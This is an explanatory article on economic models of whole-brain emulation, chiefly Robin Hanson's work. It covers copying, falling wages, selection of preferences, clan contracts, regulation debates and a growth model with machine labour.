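# Economic models of whole-brain emulation and their assumptions about social stability

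## Emulated minds and the economists who model them

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Since the 1990s a few economists, above all Robin Hanson of George Mason University, have asked what would happen to wages, growth and ownership if people could run such models as software and copy them like files. Their predictions are unusually definite. Wages would be close to the cost of computer hardware, the economy would double in weeks, and biological humans would live off their investments. These predictions depend on ordinary institutions continuing to work, with borrowers repaying the loans that finance the copies and courts upholding investors' claims. They also assume that peace would last through an economic change faster than any on record, which many of Hanson's critics doubt.

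### What an emulation is

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares whole-brain emulation to porting, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language of a program can port it without understanding what the program does. Similarly, engineers could emulate a brain without knowing how it reasons or remembers. They would need a good enough model of how each small part (a synapse, cell or cluster of cells) changes state in response to its neighbours. They would then record the state and connections of every part of a real brain and run the model on a computer. If the modelled parts behave correctly, the emulation should produce the same outputs as the original brain when given the same inputs. Hanson's article calls the result an "upload", and his later book calls it an "em".

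An emulation would start with a particular person's skills, memories and motives, which is why Hanson thinks he can apply ordinary social science to it. Designers who create artificial intelligence from scratch build a system to perform tasks, without copying a particular person.

Neuroscientists also distinguish emulation from simulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "emulation" only for a model that reaches the brain's outputs through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could write convincingly in the diarist's style but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it did not.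 The difference would matter to an employer because most jobs involve situations that no record of the worker covers.

In his 2012 talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson named the technologies that emulation requires: computers that are cheap, fast and highly parallel; scanners that capture a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail; and models of every type of brain cell that adequately describe how incoming signals become outgoing ones and alter the cell's internal state. In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he had guessed that the hardware and scanning would be ready within a few decades if trends continued, and that the cell models might well take longer. He also assumes that emulation will come before human-level AI, an assumption that recent progress in AI has made much less safe.

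### Copying, speed and storage

Factories can turn out machines quickly, but a skilled worker takes two decades or more to raise and train, and in rich countries about two-thirds of all income goes directly to wages. Emulation would remove that bottleneck, because a technician could read out the state of an emulated brain and write it into blank hardware. The copy would start with all of the original's training, and the two minds, identical at first, would diverge as their experiences differed. Hanson guessed in 2008 that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, its first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. All the copies descended from one scanned person make up a copy clan. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages in the economy.

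An emulation's speed depends on how much hardware somebody is willing to pay for. Hanson assumes that cost is proportional to speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. Describing emulations therefore requires two measures of time. Objective time is calendar time, as biological humans live it, and subjective time is time as an emulation experiences it. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, one objective year is 1,000 subjective years, and a subjective eight-hour working day takes 29 objective seconds.

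Because the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, an hour of thought costs the same at any speed. A firm that needs 1,000 hours of legal drafting can run 1,000 copies at human speed or one copy at 1,000 times human speed. Either option finishes the work in an hour for the same hardware bill. The single fast copy is better when the work is hard to divide. Hanson gives the example of a company that replaces its top 21 managers with one manager running 21 times faster, which removes the need for meetings among them.

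Because an emulation is a file, its holder can also store it, pause it or send it down a communication line. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so that losing a body would mean losing only a few minutes of memory. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes a hospital that saves a surgeon after a night's sleep, runs a copy until it tires, deletes it after the current operation, and starts again from the saved file. Hanson expects short-lived copies of roughly this kind to do most of the work in an emulation economy. An emulation with no more work to do could retire at a thousandth of its former speed for about a thousandth of the cost. Hanson warned in 1994 that a thief who steals one copy could set millions more to work in hidden places, so an emulation's liberty depends on computer security.

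### Three terms from economics

The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. If five bakers make 500 loaves a day and a sixth brings the total to 580, the marginal product of a baker is now 80 loaves. A bakery won't pay a baker more than those 80 loaves are worth to it, and competition from other bakeries stops it from paying much less. Under competition, marginal product therefore sets the price of labour, machines and land.

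*Doubling time* is how long an economy takes to double its output. Hanson estimates it at about 15 years for the industrial world, equivalent to growth of 4.7% a year, and about 900 years for the farming societies before it. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year.

An emulation's *subsistence wage* just covers its hardware, its energy and the minimum comforts it will accept. If hardware rents for a dollar an hour, power and cooling cost another dollar, and the emulation insists on 20 cents' worth of virtual comforts, its subsistence wage is $2.20 an hour. Hanson argues that cheap copying pushes wages down towards subsistence.

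### From a magazine article to a book

Hanson spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. His 1994 article, published in the magazine *Extropy*, contains no equations. He starts with one contract lawyer who is willing to have copies of herself around, and reasons from there to a population explosion, falling wages and rising total wealth. He advises readers to hold shares and real estate because the value of their own labour may collapse. He also already considers what happens if emulations refuse to repay their loans.

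Formal modelling came four years later. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a small growth model meant to cover both emulations and AI. In it, growth could easily speed up tenfold or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices. *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson 2001), a later version of the same work, uses an exogenous growth model, which takes the rate of technical progress as given and does not try to explain it.

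*The Age of Em* followed in 2016, with an enlarged paperback in 2018. In it, Hanson supposes that emulations are cheap and applies the standard findings of physics, economics and other fields to the resulting world, topic by topic. He assumes mostly competitive, lightly regulated markets, and defends that choice as the best reference point economists have, without claiming that regulation would in fact be light. In the 2012 talk he separated the transition, which runs from the first commercially useful emulations until emulations do most work, from the settled emulation era that follows, and said that he would describe the latter. Any breakdown of property or public order during the transition would therefore happen before the period he describes.

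In a passage from the book quoted by Slate Star Codex, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% without that condition. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold, but the inference is rough because both figures are minimums. It is also hard to judge whether a situation has been "usefully informed", as Hanson puts it. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, his interviewer recalls that he put the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

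Slate Star Codex accepts that these numbers are modest but thinks the book's level of detail doesn't fit them, since it spends two pages on how emulations might swear. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), was harsher. He thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people and treat them as slaves, and that in this case at least 90% of the details are wrong. He objects to one assumption, about whom employers would copy, and thinks the entire analysis depends on it.

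### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of only very small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest connectome to date, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and are still correcting the tracing. In the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and as of 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly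 $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

Emulating a brain requires more than a map of its wiring. Computer models of the worm reproduce a few basic behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain predict how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Human-scale simulations use much simplified cells and serve as feasibility tests. In March, Andregg (2026) claimed in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company, Eon Systems, had gone further, using a fly connectome and a simple neuron model to drive a virtual body at "91% behavior accuracy". Two weeks later, a University of Washington team showed that a worm's connectome, combined with suitable machine learning, could also make a virtual fly walk. Eon's head of engineering conceded to The Transmitter,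 in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the company's fly was not a full copy. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains what a wiring map leaves out, namely the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a cell fires. To infer those properties from images, researchers would need large datasets that pair molecular scans of tissue with recordings of how the same tissue responds to stimulation. Such datasets do not yet exist. According to the 2025 report, no one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

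### What the models take as given

On this record, cell models have progressed most slowly, as Hanson expected in 2008. But he also wrote that there was no reason to expect the remaining types of cell component to be harder to model than the ones already done, which now looks too optimistic.

Some critics reject the premise that brains can be emulated. *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) argues that Hanson has generalised from digital computers, which by their nature can emulate one another, and that nothing suggests a scanned brain would ever yield equivalent software. Hanson's 1994 argument is based on physics. Ordinary physical processes are finite and local, and brains tolerate small disturbances, so a good enough model of each part should exist, even if it is hard to find. That seems a reasonable argument that emulation is possible in principle, but it does not show how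 much detail is enough, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as a strictly empirical question. The economic models assume that emulation works and that emulations behave like people, and are used to work out what would follow.

They also leave open whether an emulation would be conscious. In his 2012 talk, Hanson set aside both that question and whether the emulation would really be you. In his 1994 article, he says only that an emulation must act as if it feels, and that many people will therefore believe it does. This is probably enough for analyzing supply and demand, since a copy that bargains, works and pays rent has the same effect on wages whether or not it experiences anything. But whether an emulation may legally own savings, sign for a loan or refuse deletion will depend on what legislators and judges believe about it. Hanson leaves its legal status open in his 2008 essay, with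 possibilities ranging from free minds in debt to legal slaves, and says his economic conclusions do not depend much on which it is.

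## Why cheap copying pushes wages down

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having more people like herself around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy can practise contract law as well as she can, that depends largely on whether its wages, plus interest on any savings it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

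The copy doesn't need savings, though. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, a copy could borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. The lender might be the original or an outside investor, and Hanson suggests that lender and copy might share the risk, as business partners do. So the original's wealth doesn't limit the number of copies, but her tastes might. She may enjoy the company of copies and dislike competing with them for work, and how she weighs the two determines the lowest expected income at which she will make another. She keeps copying while lawyers earn more than that, unless somebody stops her.

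Hanson concedes that most people might reject this reasoning. Wages would still fall, because the few who accept it could be copied to supply as many lawyers as the market will take. By "a few" Hanson means enough people that they can't conspire to keep their pay high. Pay for contract law would drop to near the lowest sum for which any capable emulation will work. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers grew, and a large fraction of the profession could be copies of one woman.

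Wages would fall more slowly in trades where no emulation has any training. If pay in a trade covers the minimum plus the cost of learning it, a copy can borrow to cover the training as well. Workers with rare talents would also stop earning much extra. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson reasons that the most skilled emulations would be as plentiful as any others. Employers who now limit their use of lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

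### A break-even wage

This example uses invented numbers. Hardware for one emulation costs $50,000 and never wears out, and lenders charge 10% a year. Power, cooling and maintenance cost $5,000 a year. The least the lawyer will accept for her own consumption is another $5,000. The wage at which a copy just breaks even is

interest rate × hardware price + running costs + minimum consumption = 0.10 × $50,000 + $5,000 + $5,000 = $15,000 a year.

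If contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and a copy has yearly costs of $15,000, the first copy has $85,000 a year left to divide with whoever financed it. That surplus attracts more lenders, who finance more copies. Each additional copy lowers the price of legal work a little, and copying stops being profitable once the wage falls to $15,000.

| Change to the example | Break-even wage |
|---|---|
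| None | $15,000 |
| Hardware costs $25,000 | $12,500 |
| Lenders charge 20% | $20,000 |
| Running costs double to $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Minimum consumption falls to $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Hardware lasts five years, repaid in equal instalments | about $23,200 |
| Hardware costs $1 million | $110,000 |

Of these quantities, only the consumption she requires depends on what the lawyer wants. If she were willing to consume nothing, the break-even wage would still be $10,000, because a copy earning less couldn't pay for its own computer. If she insisted on $20,000 of consumption, the break-even wage would rise to $30,000, but only if every other capable emulation insisted on at least as much. A single rival willing to accept $5,000 would bring the wage down to $15,000.

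If the hardware cost a million dollars, nobody would copy a lawyer who earns $100,000. Copying would begin in trades that paid more than $110,000 and spread to lower-paid ones as computers got cheaper.

The break-even wage also depends on the market interest rate, which Hanson expects to rise if faster emulations can make wealth grow faster. At an interest rate of 100% a year, the $50,000 computer would put the break-even wage at $60,000, and the computer's price would have to drop to $5,000 to bring the wage back to $15,000. So the argument depends on hardware prices falling at least as fast as interest rates rise, a relation that Hanson's later growth model expresses in an equation.

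In Hanson's argument, a low wage means low pay for a given piece of work. A faster emulation costs more to run and does more work each year, so its yearly income can look respectable even though the price of each contract is unchanged.

### Which people get copied

Almost any lawyer might agree to be copied if the copy earned $100,000 a year, but at $15,000 only people who want little and enjoy life anyway would agree. Their share of the population would rise with each round of copying, and Hanson expects most emulations soon to have the values of the few originals with the most extreme preferences. Investors would speed this up, since borrowers who need little have more left over for repayments. A copy also starts with exactly the preferences of its original, while children resemble their parents only loosely. After this initial selection, values could change only as fast as people change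 with age or adapt to harsh circumstances, unless someone deliberately altered the emulated minds.

Caplan (Econlib, 2016) says employers would copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If he is right, wages are more likely to fall.

Attitudes to deletion would change in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a short project costs $1,000 in computer time and has one chance in ten of earning $50,000. Nine copies out of ten will fail, run out of money and lose their hardware, but the average return is $5,000 for every $1,000 spent. A lawyer who regards each failure as a death will turn the project down. Another may accept because she thinks failure is no worse than drinking too much and forgetting a party, since the original loses only what happened after the copy split off. Her clan then gets richer. Hanson adds in a footnote that selection should favour roughly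 logarithmic preferences about short gambles, which in practice means staking part of one's wealth on good bets but never all of it.

Hanson claims that selection favours the highest long-run return on wealth, counting everything a line of copies might buy, including skills, further copies and leisure. It doesn't simply favour whoever can live on least. People who copy themselves wildly because they like the idea become numerous for a while but then fall behind in both wealth and numbers, while people who are reluctant to copy themselves own a shrinking share of the economy. In the worked example, if an extra $1,000 of comfort raises a lawyer's output by $2,000, a clan that pays for it will outgrow one that doesn't. Spending disappears only where it adds less to output than it costs, and Hanson thinks that would include raising children, because an adult copy is ready to work at once.

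### Malthus and the selection of preferences

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Hanson attributes industrial countries' escape from this to a limit on how fast people can have babies. If the economy grows faster than the population can, income per head has to rise. An emulated population doesn't have this limit, as long as somebody pays for the hardware.

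Bill Woolsey, a reader who commented on Caplan's exchange with Hanson at Econlib (2016), found a gap in this analogy. In Malthus's account, sexual desire drives population growth, and contraception broke that connection. Emulations aren't a by-product of anything pleasant, so Woolsey asked why anyone would want as many as possible. In the contract lawyer example, the motive is profit. The lawyer doesn't want more copies, but somebody pays for one because it will earn more than it costs. Nobody will finance another copy that adds less than $15,000 to output, so copying stops at that point. Woolsey is right, however, that this explanation needs people with money who want the extra output.

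Hanson's article cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) for its claim about values. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* models natural selection acting on preferences in an economy where population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People also save enough to give the highest consumption per head that the economy can maintain indefinitely, which growth theory calls the golden rule. They behave as if the welfare of future generations counted as much as their own.

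In this model, selection for maximum fitness need not produce maximum poverty. Collins's *Natural selection and saving* explains that harsh environments can select for people who like to work and save, which leads to a sparse population with a lot of capital per person. That fits Hanson's view that selection would reward good investors over mere ascetics. Hanson continued to recommend the paper in *Evolved Preferences* (1997), a mailing list post where he asked whether our descendants would want what we want.

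Hansson and Stuart describe the eventual outcome of selection, but Hanson's argument also requires selection to be fast. He concedes that among biological humans it is too slow to keep up with a changing economy. Copying would shorten a generation to the time it takes to obtain a loan and a computer. That makes rapid selection plausible, but Hanson himself extends the argument from parents raising children to lenders financing copies, and the 1990 result doesn't establish that extension. Economists still study how preferences evolve. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, a recent survey by Robson and Robalino (2025), traces patience and attitudes to risk back to hunting and gathering, a far longer timescale than Hanson has in mind.

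### Agreements to keep wages up

All this assumes that emulations compete with one another. A clan could limit its own numbers to reduce that competition, and Hanson thinks successful clans would do so to some extent. In 1994 he compared training an emulation to writing software, where the first copy is expensive and the seller charges more than the cost of making another. Suppose training the contract lawyer costs $1 million, financed at 10%. The $100,000 of yearly interest adds $100 to each copy's break-even annual wage if 1,000 copies share it, but $10,000 if there is work for only ten. Small specialised trades would therefore pay noticeably more than large ones.

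Under the arrangement Hanson has described on his blog, the clan pays for training and marketing in return for a fraction of each member's wages, and a member may split off a copy to take a new job only if the job pays enough to cover that fraction. A reader at Overcoming Bias replied that such contracts are not self-enforcing. The reader argued that a copy facing a choice between deletion and a wage below the clan's minimum has nothing to lose by breaking the agreement, and that one defector willing to be copied is enough to wipe out the clan's margin. Hanson answered that clans without such contracts would go bankrupt.

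Hanson explains why clans would want the contracts, but not who would enforce them against a member facing deletion. The wage he predicts depends on working courts. If courts can't enforce the contracts, wages fall to the cost of hardware and upkeep, and nobody will pay to train the next generation of lawyers. If courts also can't make emulations repay their loans, lenders withdraw, copying slows and wages stay higher.

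Agreements between clans would probably achieve less. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft for the paperback of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates what the best clan in a trade could charge. Out of 10 billion people whose ability follows a normal distribution, the best is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, but only about 0.15 above the second best. Using today's wage distribution to convert ability into productivity, he estimates that the best person is four to five times as productive as the median worker, but only a little over 3% more productive than the runner-up and 5% more than the third. Employers won't pay the best clan more than that extra 3%, which would let each member take about 20 more minutes of leisure in a ten-hour working day. If the two best clans set wages together and compete only with the third, the best gets 30 minutes and the second best gets 10.

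Hanson regards these figures as underestimates, because real talent has more extreme outliers than a normal distribution and because each of the world's five richest people has recently been about 10% richer than the next. A gap of that size would buy about an hour a day. Larger cartels wouldn't gain much more. If the gaps between successive clans keep narrowing at the rate Hanson gives, the best of ten colluding clans would be only about 10% more productive than the eleventh, which is free to undercut them all. In his 2012 talk, Hanson also imagined "open source" workers, who let anyone copy them and do nearly any job for the price of their hardware, so other workers could charge more only if they were better.

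### Laws against copying

Governments could limit copies directly. In 1994 Hanson thought voters might demand a ban, but he expected that some other country would allow copying or that people would do it in secret. He argued for taxing copies instead and giving the money to those who lose from the change. In the worked example, a tax of $5,000 per copy would raise the break-even wage to $20,000 and reduce the number of lawyers, but the emulations would keep none of the increase.

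The bioethicist James Hughes debated Hanson by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes proposed minimum wages for emulations, a 50-hour limit on their working week, a rule that they spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves, and control of their numbers. Hanson replied with an example in which hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year and the law sets its wage at $100 a year. An emulation called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies wouldn't complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every machine capable of running an emulation efficiently, or work out how many workers each product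 must have required. They would have to do this worldwide, because a single "free wage zone" could undercut everyone else. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, which he was willing to accept.

Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, but he gave no calculation for that limit. His John Smith example assumes almost free hardware, which makes evasion look easy. If the hardware for each emulation cost $50,000, Smith would have to hide $500 million worth of computers and their electricity bills. Regulation could therefore affect wages most in the early years, while hardware is expensive, and less as hardware gets cheaper.

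Hughes and Hanson disagreed more about policy than about wages. Hughes accepted that raising wages by law would mean far fewer emulations, just as compulsory schooling reduced the economic incentive to have children, and he held that people who don't yet exist have no right to exist. Hanson thinks that creating lives worth living is good, so he counts having fewer emulations as a drawback of the policy.

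### Time, variety and scarce resources

Even if no law prevented it, employers couldn't take on unlimited numbers of emulated lawyers overnight. Hanson points out that jobs differ and that people learn most of them by working alongside colleagues. A fast emulation could read the textbooks quickly but might then have to wait for its human co-workers. Early emulations would also lack good bodies, so he expected programmers to lose their jobs before janitors. These obstacles would delay the fall in wages, possibly for years if the first emulations are expensive and run at human speed. They would weaken as emulations made up more of the workforce and could train one another.

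Copies of one person may also think too much alike. Hanson accepts that this would be a disadvantage in creative trades, although he suspects that an emulation with a million copies would try hard to be different from them. Uniformity might even help in contract law, since a client who has dealt with one copy knows what to expect from the next. A need for variety limits how much of a trade one clan can take over, but it does much less to protect wages, because a publisher that wants 50 different novelists can still choose among the copies of 50 willing people. Wages would stay high only in work where almost every worker has to be a different person.

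Physical limits are the hardest to remove. If billions of emulations compete for electricity, cooling and sites, the price of all three may rise. In the worked example, running costs of $20,000 would put the break-even wage at $30,000. The emulation would be no better off, because the extra $15,000 would go to the owners of the power stations and land. This scarcity can stop the population from growing and keep a human lawyer employable for longer, but it doesn't lift emulations above subsistence.

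How far above subsistence emulations would live is uncertain. The Bayesian Investor blogger, reviewing *The Age of Em*, asked whether Hanson meant 1% or 50% and thought he hinted at the higher figure. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replied with a guess that 10% would be typical, which is $16,500 a year in the worked example.

### Low pay and total wealth

An audience member at Hanson's 2012 talk asked whether falling wages contradicted rapid growth. Hanson replied that the number of workers would rise much faster than wages fell. Suppose a million contract lawyers earn $100,000 each, or $100 billion in all. If copying brings the wage down to $15,000 and there is work for 20 million lawyers, total pay triples to $300 billion. If there is work for only five million, total pay falls to $75 billion. Total pay in a single trade could rise or fall, since clients may not want twenty times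 as many contracts. Hanson's claim concerns the whole economy, in which cheap labour also builds more computers, factories and power stations.

A third of each $15,000 wage is interest paid to lenders and another third buys power and upkeep, so the people who receive these payments can grow rich while the average emulation stays poor. Human lawyers would have to charge as little as the emulations and could hardly live on it. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan wrote on Econlib that the expected result was humans consuming well above subsistence, vastly outnumbered by machines that earn only enough to subsist. Humans would live this well only if they owned assets and the loans were repaid.

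Poverty would also mean something different for emulations. They wouldn't go hungry or live in filth, and Slate Star Codex remarks that a virtual world with free luxuries is a pretty good place to be poor. But they would have to work most of the time, as Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, and they would have little security. If an emulation earns 10% above subsistence, a modest fall in the price of legal work would leave it unable to pay for the computer it runs on. The Bayesian Investor review suggests that emulations could equally be called rich people with high living expenses, and that no objective measure determines which description is right.

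In his debate with Hughes, Hanson asked whether the poor are the individual copies with the lowest incomes or the clans of copies with few members. A million copies earning $15,000 each could be counted as a million poor workers or as one clan with an income of $15 billion. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, but admitted that he didn't know how to treat such a clan. If copies are counted individually, a tax on emulations to benefit displaced humans takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

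Hanson points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. At Econlib, Caplan thought that hearing this about a child's prospects would make a middle-class parent feel worse, not better. Hanson replied that he hadn't offered it as reassurance. Slate Star Codex makes a more serious objection, that people care about much besides material security, and that choosing workers who are happy to work all their lives doesn't make such a world good. The selection argument supports this objection, because if copying favours people who accept hard lives, their acceptance is very weak evidence that those lives are good. Hanson doesn't claim to have settled the question. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of notes for an online reading group, quotes his answer to readers who study such descendants closely and still want to disown them: "I cannot confidently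 say you are wrong."

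## A growth model with machine workers

The contract lawyer's break-even wage depends on the interest rate and the price of hardware. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model, changing as little else as he could, to see what happens to wages and growth across a whole economy as hardware gets cheaper. The model requires only machines that can do a person's job.

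### The production function

Hanson writes the output of the whole economy as

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Output per year |
| A | General level of technology |
| L | All labour, human and machine |
| H | Human labour, which grows with the population |
| U | Machine labour, counted in human equivalents |
| K | Capital other than computers, such as factories, roads and education |
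| M | Ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them |
| P | Cost of one unit of computer, used either as M or as U |
| I | Interest rate that investors demand |
| α, β, γ | How strongly output responds to L, K and M |
| Y_L, Y_K, Y_M | Marginal products of labour, other capital and computers |
| ln′P | Yearly growth rate of P, negative when the price falls (likewise for other quantities) |

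Economists call this form a Cobb-Douglas function. If labour rises by 1%, output rises by about α%. Hanson sets α at 0.25, so doubling the workforce alone raises output by 19%. His three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only 71%. Some other input, which the economy can't make more of, must be limiting output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, follow Hanson in using this form and call the fixed input land.

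The marginal product of labour is Y_L = αY/L, and in a competitive market the wage equals this marginal product. Wages are therefore proportional to output per worker, where the number of workers, L, includes machines once they arrive.

People either consume what the economy produces or use it to build more capital:

Y = C + K′ + P(M′ + U′).

Here C is consumption and a prime marks a yearly increase. Hanson separates computers from other capital because computer prices have long fallen much faster.

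### What a computer has to earn

Investors build factories until another one would return no more than the going interest rate, so Y_K = I. A computer has to return more than that, because it loses value while its owner holds it. Its earnings must cover both the interest on the purchase price and the fall in that price:

Y_M = (I − ln′P)P.

If computer prices halve every two years, ln′P is −(ln 2)/2, or about −0.347. At 10% interest, a $50,000 computer must then earn (0.10 + 0.347) × $50,000, or about $22,300 a year. In the lawyer example, where hardware prices were constant, interest on the same machine was only $5,000 a year. Falling prices raise the required earnings because investors can wait and buy a cheaper computer next year.

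In this model, a machine worker's subsistence wage is the cost of its hardware. The formula leaves out electricity and the emulation's minimum consumption.

### When machine labour becomes worth buying

While P is high, a machine worker would have to earn far more than a human does, so nobody builds one and U is zero. Human wages then equal αY/H and rise with output per person. At the growth rates Hanson later uses, wages rise by 2.8% a year while the amount a machine would have to earn halves every two years. If that amount starts at 100 times the human wage, the two are equal after about 12 years. Hanson assumes that machine workers are possible all along but at first too expensive, so the changeover doesn't depend on an invention at a particular date.

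Trammell and Korinek also credit Hanson's paper with observing that if people can build machines that do all work at some fixed cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable.

Once machine workers pay, investors can put the same hardware to either use, and they shift it towards whichever earns more until the returns are equal. That gives Y_L = Y_M, and therefore

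wage = (I − ln′P)P.

Humans doing the same work receive the same wage. If the interest rate is constant and computer prices fall at a steady rate, the bracketed term doesn't change, so the wage is a fixed multiple of P and halves every two years, as P does.

### From 4.3% to 45% a year

Putting these returns back into the production function gives a growth rate for the whole economy:

ln′Y = (ln′A + α̃ ln′H − γ̃ ln′P) / (1 − β − γ̃).

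Before the changeover, α̃ is α and γ̃ is γ. Afterwards, α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ, because investors now buy labour the way they buy computers. Human population growth no longer matters. Hanson's other values are β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year and general technology growth of 1% a year, with computer prices halving every two years.

Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3% a year.

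After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45% a year.

Output doubles every 16 years before the changeover and every 18 months after it. The growth rate after the changeover is 45% a year, compounded continuously, so output rises 57% in a year.

The numerator grows fivefold because cheaper computers now make labour cheaper too. The denominator roughly halves because the economy can reinvest output in workers as well as factories. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* uses a simpler form of the same multiplier. It divides the growth rate of technology by one minus capital's share of income, so automation raises growth by raising that share.

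Since L = αY/Y_L, the workforce grows at the rate of output growth plus the rate at which wages fall, or 45% + 35% = 80% a year, compounded continuously. Nearly all of these workers are machines, and their number multiplies by about 2.2 each year. After ten years, output would be 90 times larger, the workforce 2,900 times larger and the wage 1/32 of its initial level. If humans as a group kept a constant fraction of the capital, a condition Hanson states explicitly, their income per head would still double about every 19 months.

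Most of the acceleration comes from the falling price of computers, as changing the inputs shows. The last row is a case from Hanson's paper, and the two above it follow from his formula.

| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's main figures | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% | 34 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |
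| All three exponents 20% higher, general technology slower | about 4.3% | about 150% | under 6 months |

If computer prices stopped falling, an economy run by machines would grow about as fast as Hanson's model economy did without them, and wages would stop falling. The result is just as sensitive to the exponents. Raising them by 20% brings their sum to 0.92, and raising them by 30% would take it past 1, where the formula no longer gives a steady growth rate. The model predicts faster growth across a wide range of inputs, but the 45% figure depends on the specific values chosen.

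Hanson defended such growth rates by citing his own projection of historical trends. Its median estimate was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which has not happened. The projection was separate from the model, which does not predict a date. It also underlies the much faster monthly doubling in *The Age of Em*.

### Why machines first raise wages and then lower them

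In his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes human jobs as land and machine jobs as a rising sea. Jobs complement one another, since doing one better makes the others more valuable. Within a single job, though, a machine may substitute for a person. When factories began to mass-produce cars in the 1920s, machinists and car designers earned more because their work affected far more cars, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Hanson thinks the gains have outweighed the losses so far.

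In the basic model, computers stay in supporting roles until they can suddenly do everything. Hanson therefore built a second version with a continuum of job types, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Let a(b) be the number of computer units that match one person in job type b. Computers do every job below some border b, and humans do the rest. At the border an employer is indifferent between them, so

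human wage = a(b) × (I − ln′P)P.

As computers get cheaper, P falls, which lowers the wage. But the border also moves into jobs where people have a larger advantage, so a(b) rises, which raises the wage. Wages rise as long as the human advantage at the border grows faster than computer prices fall. If the advantage levels off, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If the advantage grows quickly enough without limit, wages can rise forever.

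The change would be sudden if people had about the same advantage over machines in many jobs, which would form a wide plateau. An article in IEEE Spectrum gives emulations as the obvious case. An emulation should have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so once it is cheap enough for one job, it is nearly cheap enough for most.

Hanson gives an example of how fast machines could take over jobs. Suppose people's advantage over computers is three times larger in the job type 75% of the way along the scale than in the one at 25%. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows by 22% a year, machines could go from 25% to 75% of job types in four years. Over that time, output per human relative to the price of computers has to rise ninefold. A threefold rise is needed to overcome the greater human advantage, and another threefold rise because people crowd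 into a third as many job types and so become cheaper there. Falling computer prices supply a factor of four, and growth must supply the remaining 2.25, which is 22% a year.

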